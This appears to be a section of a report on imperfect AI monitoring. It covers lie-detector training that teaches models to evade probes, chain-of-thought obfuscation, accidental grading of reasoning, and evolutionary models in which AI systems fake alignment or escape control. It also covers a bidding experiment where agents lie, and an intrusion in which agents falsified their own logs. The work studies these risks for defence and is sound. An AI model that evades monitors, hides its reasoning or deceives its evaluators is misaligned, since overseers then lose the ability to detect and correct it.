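Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what a model learns when undetected lies earn the highest reward. They created about 65,000 conversations in which a user asks an assistant about facts it has, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an educational app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that the system has been working normally.

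The experiment imitates a company that can't afford to check every answer carefully. Cheap raters prefer the deceptive answer unless something alerts them to the lie, while expensive raters always recognise it. The researchers used simulated raters and proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained a probe on 5% of the conversations, for which they had correct labels. The probe read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model.
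2. They ran the probe on the other conversations. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie that the probe caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2.
3. They turned these points into simulated choices between the two answers. A rater chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.
4. They trained the model on the choices and measured how often it lied in answer to new questions.

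The study compared two training methods, DPO and GRPO. With DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers written by someone else. With GRPO, it writes several answers to each question, a reward model scores them, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. GRPO therefore gives the model far more chances to learn which lies get past the monitor. Three of the trained models show the range of results.

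| Training method | Probe's miss rate before training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5% | 8% |
| GRPO | 43% | 93% |
| DPO | 18% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly once the probe missed more than about 25% to 30% of lies. The trained model then lied in over 85% of its answers, and the probe used in training missed nearly all of those lies. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic probes.

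This threshold is much lower than the points alone would predict. If a model lied at random, a lie would earn 2 points with probability m and −1 otherwise, where m is the miss rate. Its average reward would be 3m − 1, which exceeds the 1 point for honesty only if m is above two-thirds. With GRPO, lying became dominant at less than half that miss rate because the model learned to tell the particular lies that the probe missed. An operator who assumed that a trained model's lies would be typical would therefore greatly overestimate how much error the training can tolerate.

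The amount of deception also depended on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. When the probe missed roughly 30% of lies, a strong penalty kept deception near zero, while a weak one led to undetected deception in about 90% of answers. When the probe missed about 9%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. A developer can therefore partly compensate for a mediocre monitor by using a stronger penalty, though this would probably slow improvement on everything else.

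Those two probes differed only in their threshold. Cundy and Gleave reduced the miss rate from about 30% to about 9% by allowing a false alarm rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. A 1% rate was far too high for the operator with a million runs a day. In training, however, a false alarm leads to one extra check by an expensive rater, while a miss can teach the model to lie. An operator who uses the same detector for both should probably set a lower threshold for training than for daily monitoring.

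Evasion left some traces. Most lies from the model with the 93% rate scored just low enough to pass, but many still scored much higher than honest answers, so the probe could have caught these with a lower threshold. Cundy and Gleave also saw the answers become formulaic when they greatly weakened the penalty.

It is unclear how far the numbers apply to leading models, because the experiment used one set of conversations and models of at most 8 billion weights, which their developer had already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across three model sizes. They expect larger models to be easier to probe, which would help, but also to learn faster from the few lies that go undetected. A more capable reward model generally made the trained model more deceptive at a given miss rate. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of leading models could use such a strong penalty,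 because recent training for reasoning tends to use weaker ones.

The probe always read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained. The trained model could therefore evade detection only by changing its wording. If developers ran a probe on the model they were training, training could also change the model's internal activity, and this experiment doesn't show how well the probe would work then.

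Cundy and Gleave recommend using a lie detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies, the training method allows little exploration, and a strong penalty keeps the model close to a trusted honest version. They also recommend having monitors that are not used in training.

### Training against the chain of thought

Developers could also penalise a model when its chain of thought reveals a plan to misbehave. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), with models that cheated to earn rewards in training. According to Cundy and Gleave's summary, the chain of thought changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. The models still cheated, and an operator would have lost the evidence of it.

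OpenAI therefore proposed applying monitors in training only to a model's outputs, not to its chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that this doesn't fully protect the chain of thought. A model that learns to produce harmless-looking outputs may also begin to write harmless-looking reasoning, since the same network writes both. Harmless-looking reasoning may also make a harmless-looking output more likely, and training that rewards the output also strengthens the preceding reasoning. The paper offers a countermeasure for each effect.

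The danger depends on what the reward favours. Training a model to reason in clear English would presumably do less harm than training it never to mention cheating. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that their team at Google DeepMind has developed a framework for analysing when developers can optimise the chain of thought without seriously threatening its readability. They see this as a way to preserve readability for longer, and are also preparing in case it is lost.

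### Accidental training on reasoning

Keeping the chain of thought out of training can be hard because a developer may have thousands of training tasks, written by many teams, each with its own program for calculating the reward. If even one of these programs receives the full record of the model's work instead of only the final output, the reward can depend on the chain of thought.

Anthropic repeatedly exposed its models' chain of thought to the reward calculation during training, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. One technical error did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples,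 mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because staff were unclear about whether they wanted to avoid this.

Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance of finding none among 100 is only about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood suggests an automatic test for such cases, in which developers change only the reasoning in a record and see whether the reward changes.

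In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its chains of thought out of training. In its March 2026 announcement on controllability, OpenAI referred to an ongoing commitment not to put direct pressure on the reasoning of its leading models. OpenAI later built a system to detect such training and found that it had happened in some of its models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's attempts.

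OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Its graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the error and found no difference in the score. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure caused.

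The other 20% comes from effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its reward each time. This would happen in only about 15 of every million attempts overall, but with a very large amount of training the model might learn never to mention the goal. Its monitorability score wouldn't change, because the score measures other things. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that training suppressed warning signs of this kind. OpenAI's staff consider the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

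Even then, the chain of thought could remain useful for catching harmful actions that require a lot of written reasoning. But the operator would lose the remarks the model doesn't need to make, such as an occasional admission of a goal its developers didn't intend. Those remarks might have been the first evidence that training had gone wrong.

Redwood also warns against focusing only on these accidents. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on misleading habits of reasoning. Ordinary training on outputs also affects the reasoning. Either could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

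### When a developer retrains until nothing triggers an alarm

A developer that detects misconduct will normally retrain the model and test it again. If the developer repeats this until its detectors find nothing, the misconduct may have stopped, or it may have changed into a form that the detectors miss. Redwood Research warns in its post on Anthropic that selecting against the cheating developers observe might push a model towards cheating they are more likely to miss. This can happen even if no verdict enters the reward calculation, because developers select against detected misconduct each time they decide to retrain.

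The same repetition can also be useful. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* notes that a way to detect misalignment would let researchers develop methods of removing it, by repeatedly testing against their detectors or even training against them. This would be more useful with a more robust detector. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further, arguing that training against imperfect proxies can help produce the behaviour developers want, and points out that current language models are fairly well aligned in some important ways. Cundy and Gleave's honest models give this view some support, at least when the monitor is accurate and training stays cautious.

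Most of the disagreement is about whether the developer can tell which outcome it got. To tell, the developer needs a held-out monitor, one that has had no influence on the model's training. Suppose half of all retrained models are sound and the rest have a hidden fault. Suppose also that the held-out monitor flags 80% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. If the developer discards every flagged model and trains a new one independently, the first model to pass has an 82% chance of being sound. If it instead trains one model on this monitor's verdicts until the model passes, the chance that the model is sound may be no better than the original 50%.

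Held-out monitors can't make up for training that nearly always fails. If only 1% of retrained models are sound, the first one to pass has about a 4% chance of being sound, even though the monitor is as accurate as before. If a second held-out monitor is added and its errors are independent of the first's, a model that passes both has a 17% chance. A developer that has discarded many models in a row should therefore place less trust in the one that finally passes.

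A held-out monitor adds less the more its misses overlap with those of the monitor used in training. Suppose the training monitor misses 5% of misconduct, and the misconduct that remains after training is exactly what it missed. A held-out monitor with the same miss rate and independent errors would catch 95% of what remains. If both monitors miss the same 4% of all misconduct, as in the earlier example of correlated misses, the held-out monitor would catch only about a fifth of what remains. The held-out monitor should therefore use a different kind of evidence from the training monitor if possible.

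A held-out monitor also gradually becomes less useful, because each time developers change the training in response to its results, some information about the monitor enters the training. Choosing one model out of eight conveys at most three bits, far less than scoring millions of individual answers. But the selection adds up over years of development, with each model partly trained on text from its predecessors. Behavioural tests also become less useful in this way. Redwood warns that training on scenarios that resemble the tests may make a model better at recognising tests.

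A monitor may also lose some value even if it never influences training. In July 2026, OpenAI used the term "reward-seeking" for a model's habit, related to metagaming, of adapting its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. OpenAI counts monitors in everyday use as graders too. If a model had this habit, the developer would need not only to keep the monitor out of training but also to use checks that the model doesn't know about or can't tell apart from ordinary work.

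## How accurate human judgement must be when AI systems are copied and selected

Selection, as well as training, determines which AI systems exist. Companies choose which models to release, how many copies to run and which to build on, and customers choose which to pay for. Models that are chosen more often become more common. Biologists have a mathematical theory of how such selection changes a population, and several researchers have applied it to AI. Some of their mathematical models give an explicit minimum for how accurately people must judge AI behaviour.

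### Alignment as insurance

Lo and Zhao model a population of AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that runs a copy of a model. Instances that follow the same inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment, lasting roughly three months to a year. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to serve humans, for example by maintaining infrastructure. A self-directed instance uses all its resources to produce more copies. If c is 0.10, an aligned instance produces 90 copies for every 100 that a self-directed one produces.

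On these terms alone, alignment would disappear. The services might make people better able to support AI, but every lineage would share that benefit, while only the aligned instances would be worse off for providing the services. Alignment can survive in the model because instances also share weaknesses. In each generation, a shock hits all instances at once with probability p, such as a flaw in shared weights or a power supply failure. People do much of the work of restoring instances after a shock.

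People try to restore the aligned instances but make mistakes. They restore an aligned instance with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The miss rate and the false alarm rate are therefore both 1 − s, and people who choose at random have an accuracy of 50%. In this model, alignment puts a lineage at a disadvantage in every ordinary generation and benefits it after a shock, provided people can tell aligned instances from self-directed ones.

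### The minimum accuracy

Suppose p is 0.02, so a shock comes once in 50 generations on average, and no lineage can restore itself. If 1% of a fully self-directed lineage becomes aligned, the lineage leaves 0.1% fewer copies in an ordinary generation. After a shock, at a targeting accuracy of 90%, people restore 10.8% of the lineage instead of 10%, which is 8% more. Growth compounds over the generations, so the net effect depends on the average percentage loss and the average percentage gain. The loss is 0.98 × 0.1%, or 0.098%, and the gain is 0.02 × 8%, or 0.16%, so selection favours the change.

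When human judgement is 80% accurate, restoration rises only from 20% to 20.6% of the lineage, a relative increase of 3%. The average gain is then 0.06%, which is less than the loss, so selection removes the aligned instances.

Lo and Zhao also allow for lineages that can partly restore themselves. Let h<sub>A</sub> be the number of copies an instance leaves after a shock without human help, and h<sub>H</sub> the number that human restoration adds. Selection favours some alignment only if s is above

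s<sub>min</sub> = [(1 − p) × c × (1 + h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub>) + p] / [(1 − p) × c + 2p].

With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the minimum accuracy is 0.118/0.138, or 85.5%, if AI systems can't restore themselves. It rises to 92.6% if their capacity to restore themselves is a tenth of what humans provide. Once that capacity reaches about a fifth of what humans provide, even perfect judgement isn't enough, because too little of a lineage's recovery depends on how it has behaved.

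Even above the minimum, some instances in a lineage may not be aligned. The table shows the share of aligned instances that gives the fastest long-run growth in the same example.

| Targeting accuracy | Aligned share, no self-restoration | Aligned share, self-restoration at a tenth of human capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 99% | 19% | 9% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% |

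The share can't exceed p/c, which is 20% here, because a lineage gains nothing from more insurance than the risk justifies. The minimum accuracy is just as sensitive to p and c. If shocks are ten times rarer (p = 0.002), the minimum rises from 85.5% to 98%. If alignment takes only 2% of a lineage's resources instead of 10% (c = 0.02), the minimum falls to 66%.

The formula uses a single error rate for misses and false alarms, but the same comparison of gains and losses works when the two rates differ. Without self-restoration, people in the example have to be about six times as likely to restore an aligned instance as a self-directed one. A monitor with a miss rate of 10% would meet this condition even if its false alarm rate were 40%, but one with a miss rate of 20% couldn't meet it even with no false alarms. Misses do more damage because they let self-directed instances have the protection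 of being restored without giving up what aligned instances give up for it.

Someone also has to act on the monitor's verdict. If the monitor is wrong 10% of the time and the organisation makes the restoration decision the verdict calls for 95% of the time, the overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, which is barely above the minimum even though each stage looks reasonably good.

People can lower the required accuracy by rewarding aligned systems in ordinary times too, for example with extra computing power. If the reward is a fraction B of what an instance normally produces, selection favours complete alignment when (2s − 1) × B is at least c. With c = 0.10 and a reward of 20%, the required accuracy is 75%. An operator with a mediocre monitor may therefore benefit more from increasing the rewards for good conduct than from slightly improving the monitor's accuracy.

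### Why human survival needs higher accuracy

Some alignment may not be enough to keep people safe. In Lo and Zhao's simplified model of the human population,

human growth = growth without AI + AI influence × (aligned share × benefit − self-directed share × harm).

As AI systems become more numerous relative to people, their influence increases. If that influence can grow without limit, the part in brackets eventually outweighs everything else. This part is positive only if the aligned share of instances exceeds harm/(benefit + harm). For example, if an aligned instance does nine times as much good as a self-directed one does harm, more than 10% of instances must be aligned. The table shows how accurate human judgement must be for selection to produce the required share, again with p = 0.02 and c = 0.10.

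| Benefit relative to harm | Required aligned share | Accuracy needed, no self-restoration | Accuracy needed, self-restoration at a tenth of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 5% | 88.3% | 95.9% |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 91.5% | 99.8% |
| 17 to 3 | 15% | 95.4% | Impossible |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | Impossible | Impossible |

People who judged AI systems with 90% accuracy would see some good behaviour in the nine-to-one case and might take it as a sign that selection was working. But the share of aligned systems would settle at 8%, and the harm would still outweigh the benefit.

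The danger is greatest when the AI population can outgrow the human one without help. If AI systems can't restore themselves, a declining human population restores fewer of them after each shock, and AI's influence falls. Lo and Zhao prove that in this case AI does not drive the human population to zero, so dependence on people gives some protection even when human judgement is poor.

That dependence may not last. A lineage could invest in its own recovery instead of serving people, and in the model, selection abruptly starts to favor self-reliance once this investment protects the lineage more than alignment does. Population growth alone can cause the same switch if people can restore only a fixed number of instances, because each instance can then expect less help while its capacity to recover on its own stays the same.

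Accurate judgement may not last either, because checking AI systems takes effort and everyone benefits from the result. Suppose people who check carefully judge with 98% accuracy and everyone else restores instances at random. About 74% of people would have to check carefully to reach the minimum overall accuracy of 85.5%. If the others receive the same benefits, careful judges gradually disappear in the model, and alignment is lost as they do.

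Chance can also decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with a targeting accuracy of 98% and AI systems that could partly restore themselves. Only 52% of the simulations reached the level of alignment people needed within ten human generations. In one that did, five shocks in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI. In another simulation, there was only one shock, so AI grew faster, and the human population declined.

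### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

At present, people don't have to wait for a shock to influence which systems spread. They can withhold computing power from a system that behaves badly or refuse to deploy it. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty π, the fraction of its copies that a system loses when people judge it to be self-directed. The judgement is wrong with probability ε for both aligned and self-directed systems. To isolate the effect of the penalty, they leave out shocks and rewards and compare four types of system:

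- A self-directed system escapes the penalty only when people misjudge it, so on average it keeps 1 − (1 − ε)π of its copies.
- A compliant system pays the cost of alignment and sometimes suffers the penalty by mistake, so it keeps (1 − c)(1 − επ).
- A system that only appears aligned pays for the appearance, which always convinces the evaluators. At a cost of 0.15 it keeps 0.85, whatever the penalty.
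- A system that escapes pays to copy itself outside the channels people control. At a cost of 0.20 it keeps 0.80.

With c = 0.10 and an error rate of 10%, different penalties favour different types. The table shows the share of its copies that each type keeps.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears aligned | Escapes | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.0% | 89.1% | 85% | 80% | Self-directed |
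| 0.4 | 64.0% | 86.4% | 85% | 80% | Compliant |
| 0.8 | 28.0% | 82.8% | 85% | 80% | Appears aligned |

The limits of the useful range follow from two comparisons. Compliant systems outgrow self-directed ones if (1 − c)(1 − επ) is greater than 1 − (1 − ε)π, which rearranges to

π > c/(1 − 2ε + cε) = 0.10/0.81 ≈ 0.123.

They outgrow systems that only appear aligned, the cheaper of the two evasions, if (1 − c)(1 − επ) is greater than 0.85. This gives

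π < (0.15 − c)/[ε(1 − c)] = 0.05/0.09 ≈ 0.556.

Real compliance therefore spreads only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. The range narrows as judgement gets worse.

| Error rate | Penalties that favour real compliance |
|---|---|
| 5% | Anything above 0.110 |
| 10% | 0.123 to 0.556 |
| 20% | 0.161 to 0.278 |
| 25% | 0.190 to 0.222 |
| 30% | None |

The two limits meet when 0.10/(1 − 1.9ε) equals 0.05/(0.9ε). Multiplying out gives 0.09ε = 0.05 − 0.095ε, so ε is 0.05/0.185, or about 27%. Above that error rate, no penalty makes real compliance the best strategy. The UK AI Security Institute measured miss rates of 19% and 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If false alarms were as common as misses, a 19% rate would leave a narrow range of penalties that work, and a 51% rate would leave none.

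Both kinds of error raise the lower limit, but only false alarms create the upper one. False alarms take copies away from systems that really comply, while a system that convincingly appears to comply loses nothing. This reverses the advice for restoration, where an operator could tolerate many false alarms to avoid misses. An operator that sets its monitor to flag almost everything and punishes severely could end up with systems that are mainly good at looking innocent.

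The limit of 27% also depends on the cost of deception. If appearing aligned cost 0.11 instead of 0.15, the range would close at an error rate of about 9%. If it cost no more than real alignment, no penalty would work, however accurately people judged everyone else. Raising this cost is therefore another way to tolerate more error. If appearing aligned and escaping each cost at least 0.20, the range would stay open up to an error rate of about 36%.

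### What happens when control ends

If people lose the power to decide which systems spread, the good behaviour they established may not survive. A population that only appeared aligned will show its true behaviour as soon as appearing aligned no longer helps systems spread, even if no system plans this or changes its goals.

Real alignment lasts longer, but it erodes if people then restore systems at random and offer no other reward. If alignment uses 5% of a lineage's resources, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls by about 5% each generation. After 50 generations, a population that began with equal numbers would have about 13 self-directed instances for every aligned one.

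If people still favour aligned systems to some extent, the decline is slower and easier to overlook. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which penalties and rewards had made most of the population aligned before both ended. Over the next 50 generations the aligned share averaged at least 87% in each case, although it was heading for 48%, 38% and 20%. Getting close to those values typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations, depending on the case. An operator who measured behaviour accurately soon after control ended would therefore learn little about how far the aligned share would eventually fall.

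Control also depends on people who can manage without AI, since nobody can switch off a system they can't do without. In the model, the penalty people can impose is proportional to the share of them who keep this ability. Keeping it lowers their reproductive success and is useful only when AI fails, so more reliable AI can make people less able to control it. Suppose the ability reduces reproductive success by 30%, effective control requires 40% of people to have it, and there are 50 AI generations in a human generation. If AI fails in 1% of its generations, selection favours the ability in everyone. If AI fails in only 0.2%, the share of people with the ability falls to 32%, which is too low for effective control.

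### When deception helps a system spread

Lo and Zhao assume that a lineage inherits its behaviour unchanged. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers systems that design their own successors. Biological mutations are small and random, but an AI system could design a successor very unlike itself. People control only fitness, which here means how much computing power they give to each program's successors.

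A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-term success. Suppose one program gets three copies but its successors get only one each, while another program and all its successors get two each. After three generations, the first has 3 descendants and the second has 8. An operator who evaluates only the current programs would wrongly choose the first. Fitness might even fall forever if every program designed successors worse than itself.

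Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy produces only exact copies of itself, so it preserves whatever success the population has already achieved.

High fitness is good for people only if it measures something they want. Harris shows that if deceiving the evaluators adds to a program's fitness, evolution selects for both real ability and deception. Suppose a program earns 8 points for real ability and 2 more by fooling the evaluators. An equally able honest program would get only 8, and an equally deceptive program with an ability of 5 would get only 7, so both would become less common. The remaining population is both very capable and very good at deception.

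This result differs from Lo and Zhao's because no minimum accuracy eliminates the problem. Better evaluation reduces the advantage gained from deception, but any advantage that remains still has an effect. Even a population with excellent average behaviour could include one program that causes a catastrophe, and Harris shows that the population's expected value to people can then be disastrous. The model leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs don't adapt their designs to how people behave.

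Some experimental evidence suggests that competition rewards deception when the judge can't check the facts. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six language models compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had access to the facts about its own abilities and costs. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said, while an auditor, also GPT-4o, had the true information. After a session, the bidding agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions.

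In the main comparison, the agents usually lied from the start, although nobody told them to. Depending on the model, the auditor found at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions. After one rewrite, GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its statements that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. Both figures rose for all six models. The agents had no new abilities, so they must have won by presenting themselves differently.

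Ying and colleagues also encouraged some agents to become more honest, and these agents could win too. In one setting, the honesty-guided version of Gemini won every contract. But it made more deceptive claims per session than agents without such guidance, although a smaller share of its statements contained any. It is therefore unclear whether honesty explains its wins. Strategies developed under guidance to deceive also transferred better to new scenarios, where Qwen won all of its contracts with such a strategy and 67% with an honesty-guided one.

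The experiment is only a partial test of the evolutionary models. Each agent changed its instructions once, its weights stayed the same, and no population of copies competed over generations. The same model also chose the winners and counted the lies, so it could have misjudged both. But the experiment does reproduce the most important condition in Lo and Zhao's model, a judge whose decisions depend on appearances.

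### Why it matters that others can see what a system wants

Economists have studied a similar problem in people. A preference for helping others leaves the helper worse off, so it should disappear unless it also brings some advantage. Lo and Zhao cite Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) among earlier work on when such preferences can survive. One answer is that they survive only if others can observe them and return the help.

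A simple example shows why observation matters. Suppose that each time someone helps, the helper loses 1 point and the other person gains 3. Helpers want to help only other helpers, while selfish people help nobody. If nobody can tell the two apart, helpers have to help everyone or no one. If they help everyone, they always end up 1 point behind selfish people, who receive the same help without giving any. If everyone can tell them apart, helpers gain 2 points from each other and selfish people gain nothing.

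When observation is imperfect, the accuracy that helpers need depends on how common they are. If nearly everyone is a helper, helpers do better than selfish people as long as accuracy is above 60%. If half the population are helpers, they need 67%, and if only a tenth are, they need 86%. When helpers are rare, most of their mistakes benefit selfish people, and few other helpers are around to return their help. Society can therefore maintain good conduct with observation that would be too inaccurate to establish it.

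In Lo and Zhao's model, people observe AI systems' behaviour but not their goals. A system that imitates good conduct well enough can get the same help as a real helper. The example assumes that selfish people can't pretend to be helpers, and this is its most doubtful assumption when applied to AI.

### Conduct that training wears away

Harris suggests reducing the reward for deception by choosing which systems to copy by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This removes the evaluators whom a system could deceive, but an objective score may not reflect how the system achieved it.

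Brennan, Lo and Zhao model that danger in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026). Their agent either completes its task or obeys a rule of conduct when the two conflict, for instance when someone asks for a document they may not be authorised to see. All copies of the agent face the same situation, and only those that take the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose people reward completing the task 80% of the time and obeying the rule 20%. A lineage that always completes the task dies out the first time people reward the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% obey the rule, matching the rewards.

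In an automated test environment that rewards only task completion, the best strategy is to complete the task every time, even when that means breaking a rule. An agent can therefore learn good conduct from people and lose it in later training. Suppose an agent counts how often it has been rewarded for following a rule and for breaking it, starting each count at one, and chooses between the two in proportion to the counts. After people have rewarded it 100 times for following the rule, it breaks the rule about 1% of the time. Ten rounds of task-only training that reward breaking the rule raise this to about 10%, and 100 rounds raise it to 50%. If people had rewarded it 1,000 times for following the rule, ten rounds would raise violations only to about 1%, and reaching 50% would take 1,000 rounds.

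Brennan and colleagues also find that deeper experience takes proportionally more training to reverse. But violations can become a problem long before the agent's main tendency changes. An agent that remembers only its recent experience is more vulnerable, because new training replaces the old lessons as well as outweighing them. A fixed prohibition avoids this erosion, but if people chose the wrong rule, they can't correct it through further experience. The experiments used small neural networks, so they don't show that deployed language models lose good conduct in the same way.

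### Faster progress towards the wrong target

An evaluation can also use the wrong standard of good behaviour. *On Goodhart's law* and the other work on proxies considered this problem within training. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines it in systems that improve themselves by generating variants, evaluating them and keeping the best. Such systems improve faster when they generate more variants. If the evaluation has the wrong target, more variants also bring the system to that target faster, and its measured performance improves throughout.

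The 80-to-20 example shows why this could be hard to notice. Suppose an agent starts by completing the task in 50% of cases, the best rate is 80%, and the evaluator mistakenly aims for 95%. At 50%, the lineage grows about 18% less per generation than it could. As the agent moves towards 80%, its real performance and its score both improve. Past 80%, its score keeps improving while its real performance gets worse, and at 95% the lineage grows about 13% less per generation than it could. Checks against reality made before the agent reached 80% would have seemed to confirm that the evaluator was reliable.

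Selection based on real outcomes can eventually correct an error in the evaluation, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow. An operator who doubles the number of variants a system tries therefore has less time to discover that the evaluation is wrong. Similarly, under the data-rate theorem, a deviation that grows faster requires more information per step to control.

### How far to trust the thresholds

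Nobody has measured the quantities in these formulas. The probability of a shock is especially uncertain, because there is no record of failures that wiped out every AI instance except those people restored. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts.

They tested how much the results depend on the numbers by drawing 400,000 combinations from wide ranges. For example, the probability of a shock varied from 0.1% to 5%, and the cost of alignment from 2% to 50%. AI systems couldn't restore themselves in any of the combinations, which favours alignment. Even so, selection produced some alignment in only 7.9% of the combinations, and as much as people needed in 2.4%. Restricting the draws to highly accurate judgement raised these figures to 48.5% and 10.4%. Adding an ordinary reward of 20% to the original ranges raised the share with as much alignment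 as people needed from 2.4% to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of survival, but they suggest that better monitoring would often not be enough by itself.

The assumption that instances behave independently makes the original threshold too lenient for some systems. A mix of aligned and self-directed instances can protect a lineage, but copies of one model may all act alike. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which copies always act alike. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and no self-restoration, selection then favours alignment only if the targeting accuracy is above about 99.4%, compared with 85.5% for independent copies. The 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face intrusion show that copies can act together, though the other agents in the same test did not take part.

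Human errors may not be independent either. In the model, people judge each instance separately, so their mistakes average out. A real company would more likely decide whether to restore or retire a whole AI model, and one wrong decision would affect every copy.

Other assumptions make the models too pessimistic. Besides choosing among existing systems, developers can select the training data, change what they reward and repair a fault once they find it, without waiting for better lineages to spread. In the simulations of life after control, the slow decline took at least 600 generations, or 150 years at four generations a year. Developers would replace their methods many times in that period. Today's systems also depend almost entirely on people for computing power, which keeps self-restoration low.

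The thresholds matter most when AI systems are copied quickly and nobody examines individual changes, as when agents rewrite their own instructions or design large numbers of successors. A company may then influence the outcome mainly through the rule that decides which versions continue, and errors in that rule affect every later version.

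## Policies that keep monitoring adequate or reduce how much is needed

Operators can improve imperfect monitoring, or they can change the system and its surroundings so that the remaining errors do less harm. AI companies have adopted both kinds of policy, mostly voluntarily and in many cases only after the Hugging Face intrusion. Experiments support some of these policies, but others rest on arguments that nobody has tested on a leading model.

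### Keeping the reasoning readable

One inexpensive policy is to calculate training rewards without using the chain of thought. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026, which recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This policy has better support than most, because in OpenAI's 2025 experiments, models kept cheating after training had taught them not to write about it. The developer does give up some information, since a grader that sees only outputs can't penalise a model that planned to cheat and then happened to solve the task honestly.

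Developers have broken this rule by accident, so a promise to follow it isn't enough. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* (2026), a community post, reports that the errors OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 affected versions of GPT Instant from 5.1 to 5.4, among other models. Redwood Research's proposed test, which changes only the reasoning in a record, would let an auditor confirm that a company keeps its promise.

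Hiding a model's reasoning from graders helps only if the model still needs to write its reasoning out. Designs that do more of the work internally, such as the looped architecture reported for Astra, could remove that need. A company that gave up these designs on its own might lose customers to one that didn't, so a voluntary ban could easily break down. The case for a ban also rests mostly on predictions about later models, because OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes.

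A more flexible rule would leave the design to the developer and set a minimum for monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A minimum would have to specify the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, because monitors with very different miss rates can get the same score on OpenAI's scale. The choice of tests also matters, because a developer could pass by choosing tasks that require a lot of writing. Most of the gap between Astra and its predecessor disappeared when OpenAI compared only long chains of thought.

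### What a safety case would have to show

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

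The table lists the main things a developer would have to show under the guidelines, as The Indian Express reports them, and a problem that could remain in each case.

| Evidence required | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Graders can't see the chain of thought | Training on outputs can still change the reasoning |
| Staff and agents have cleaned the training data, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the test | Nobody may recognise a new kind of exploit |
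| Recognition of tests stays below a level that would block progress | The model may recognise tests without writing so |
| Recent versions of the model have tried to break out of the test environment, and developers have closed the gaps they found | The next version may find other gaps |
| A live monitor misses little, alerts a person and automatically pauses the run | Some activity may be outside the monitor's view |
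| Nobody can alter the records of what agents did | An entry may be false from the start |

The last row matters because agents in the Hugging Face intrusion put false entries in some of their own transcripts. Storage that prevents later changes would have preserved those entries, so an operator would also need a second record that the agent can't write to, such as a network log.

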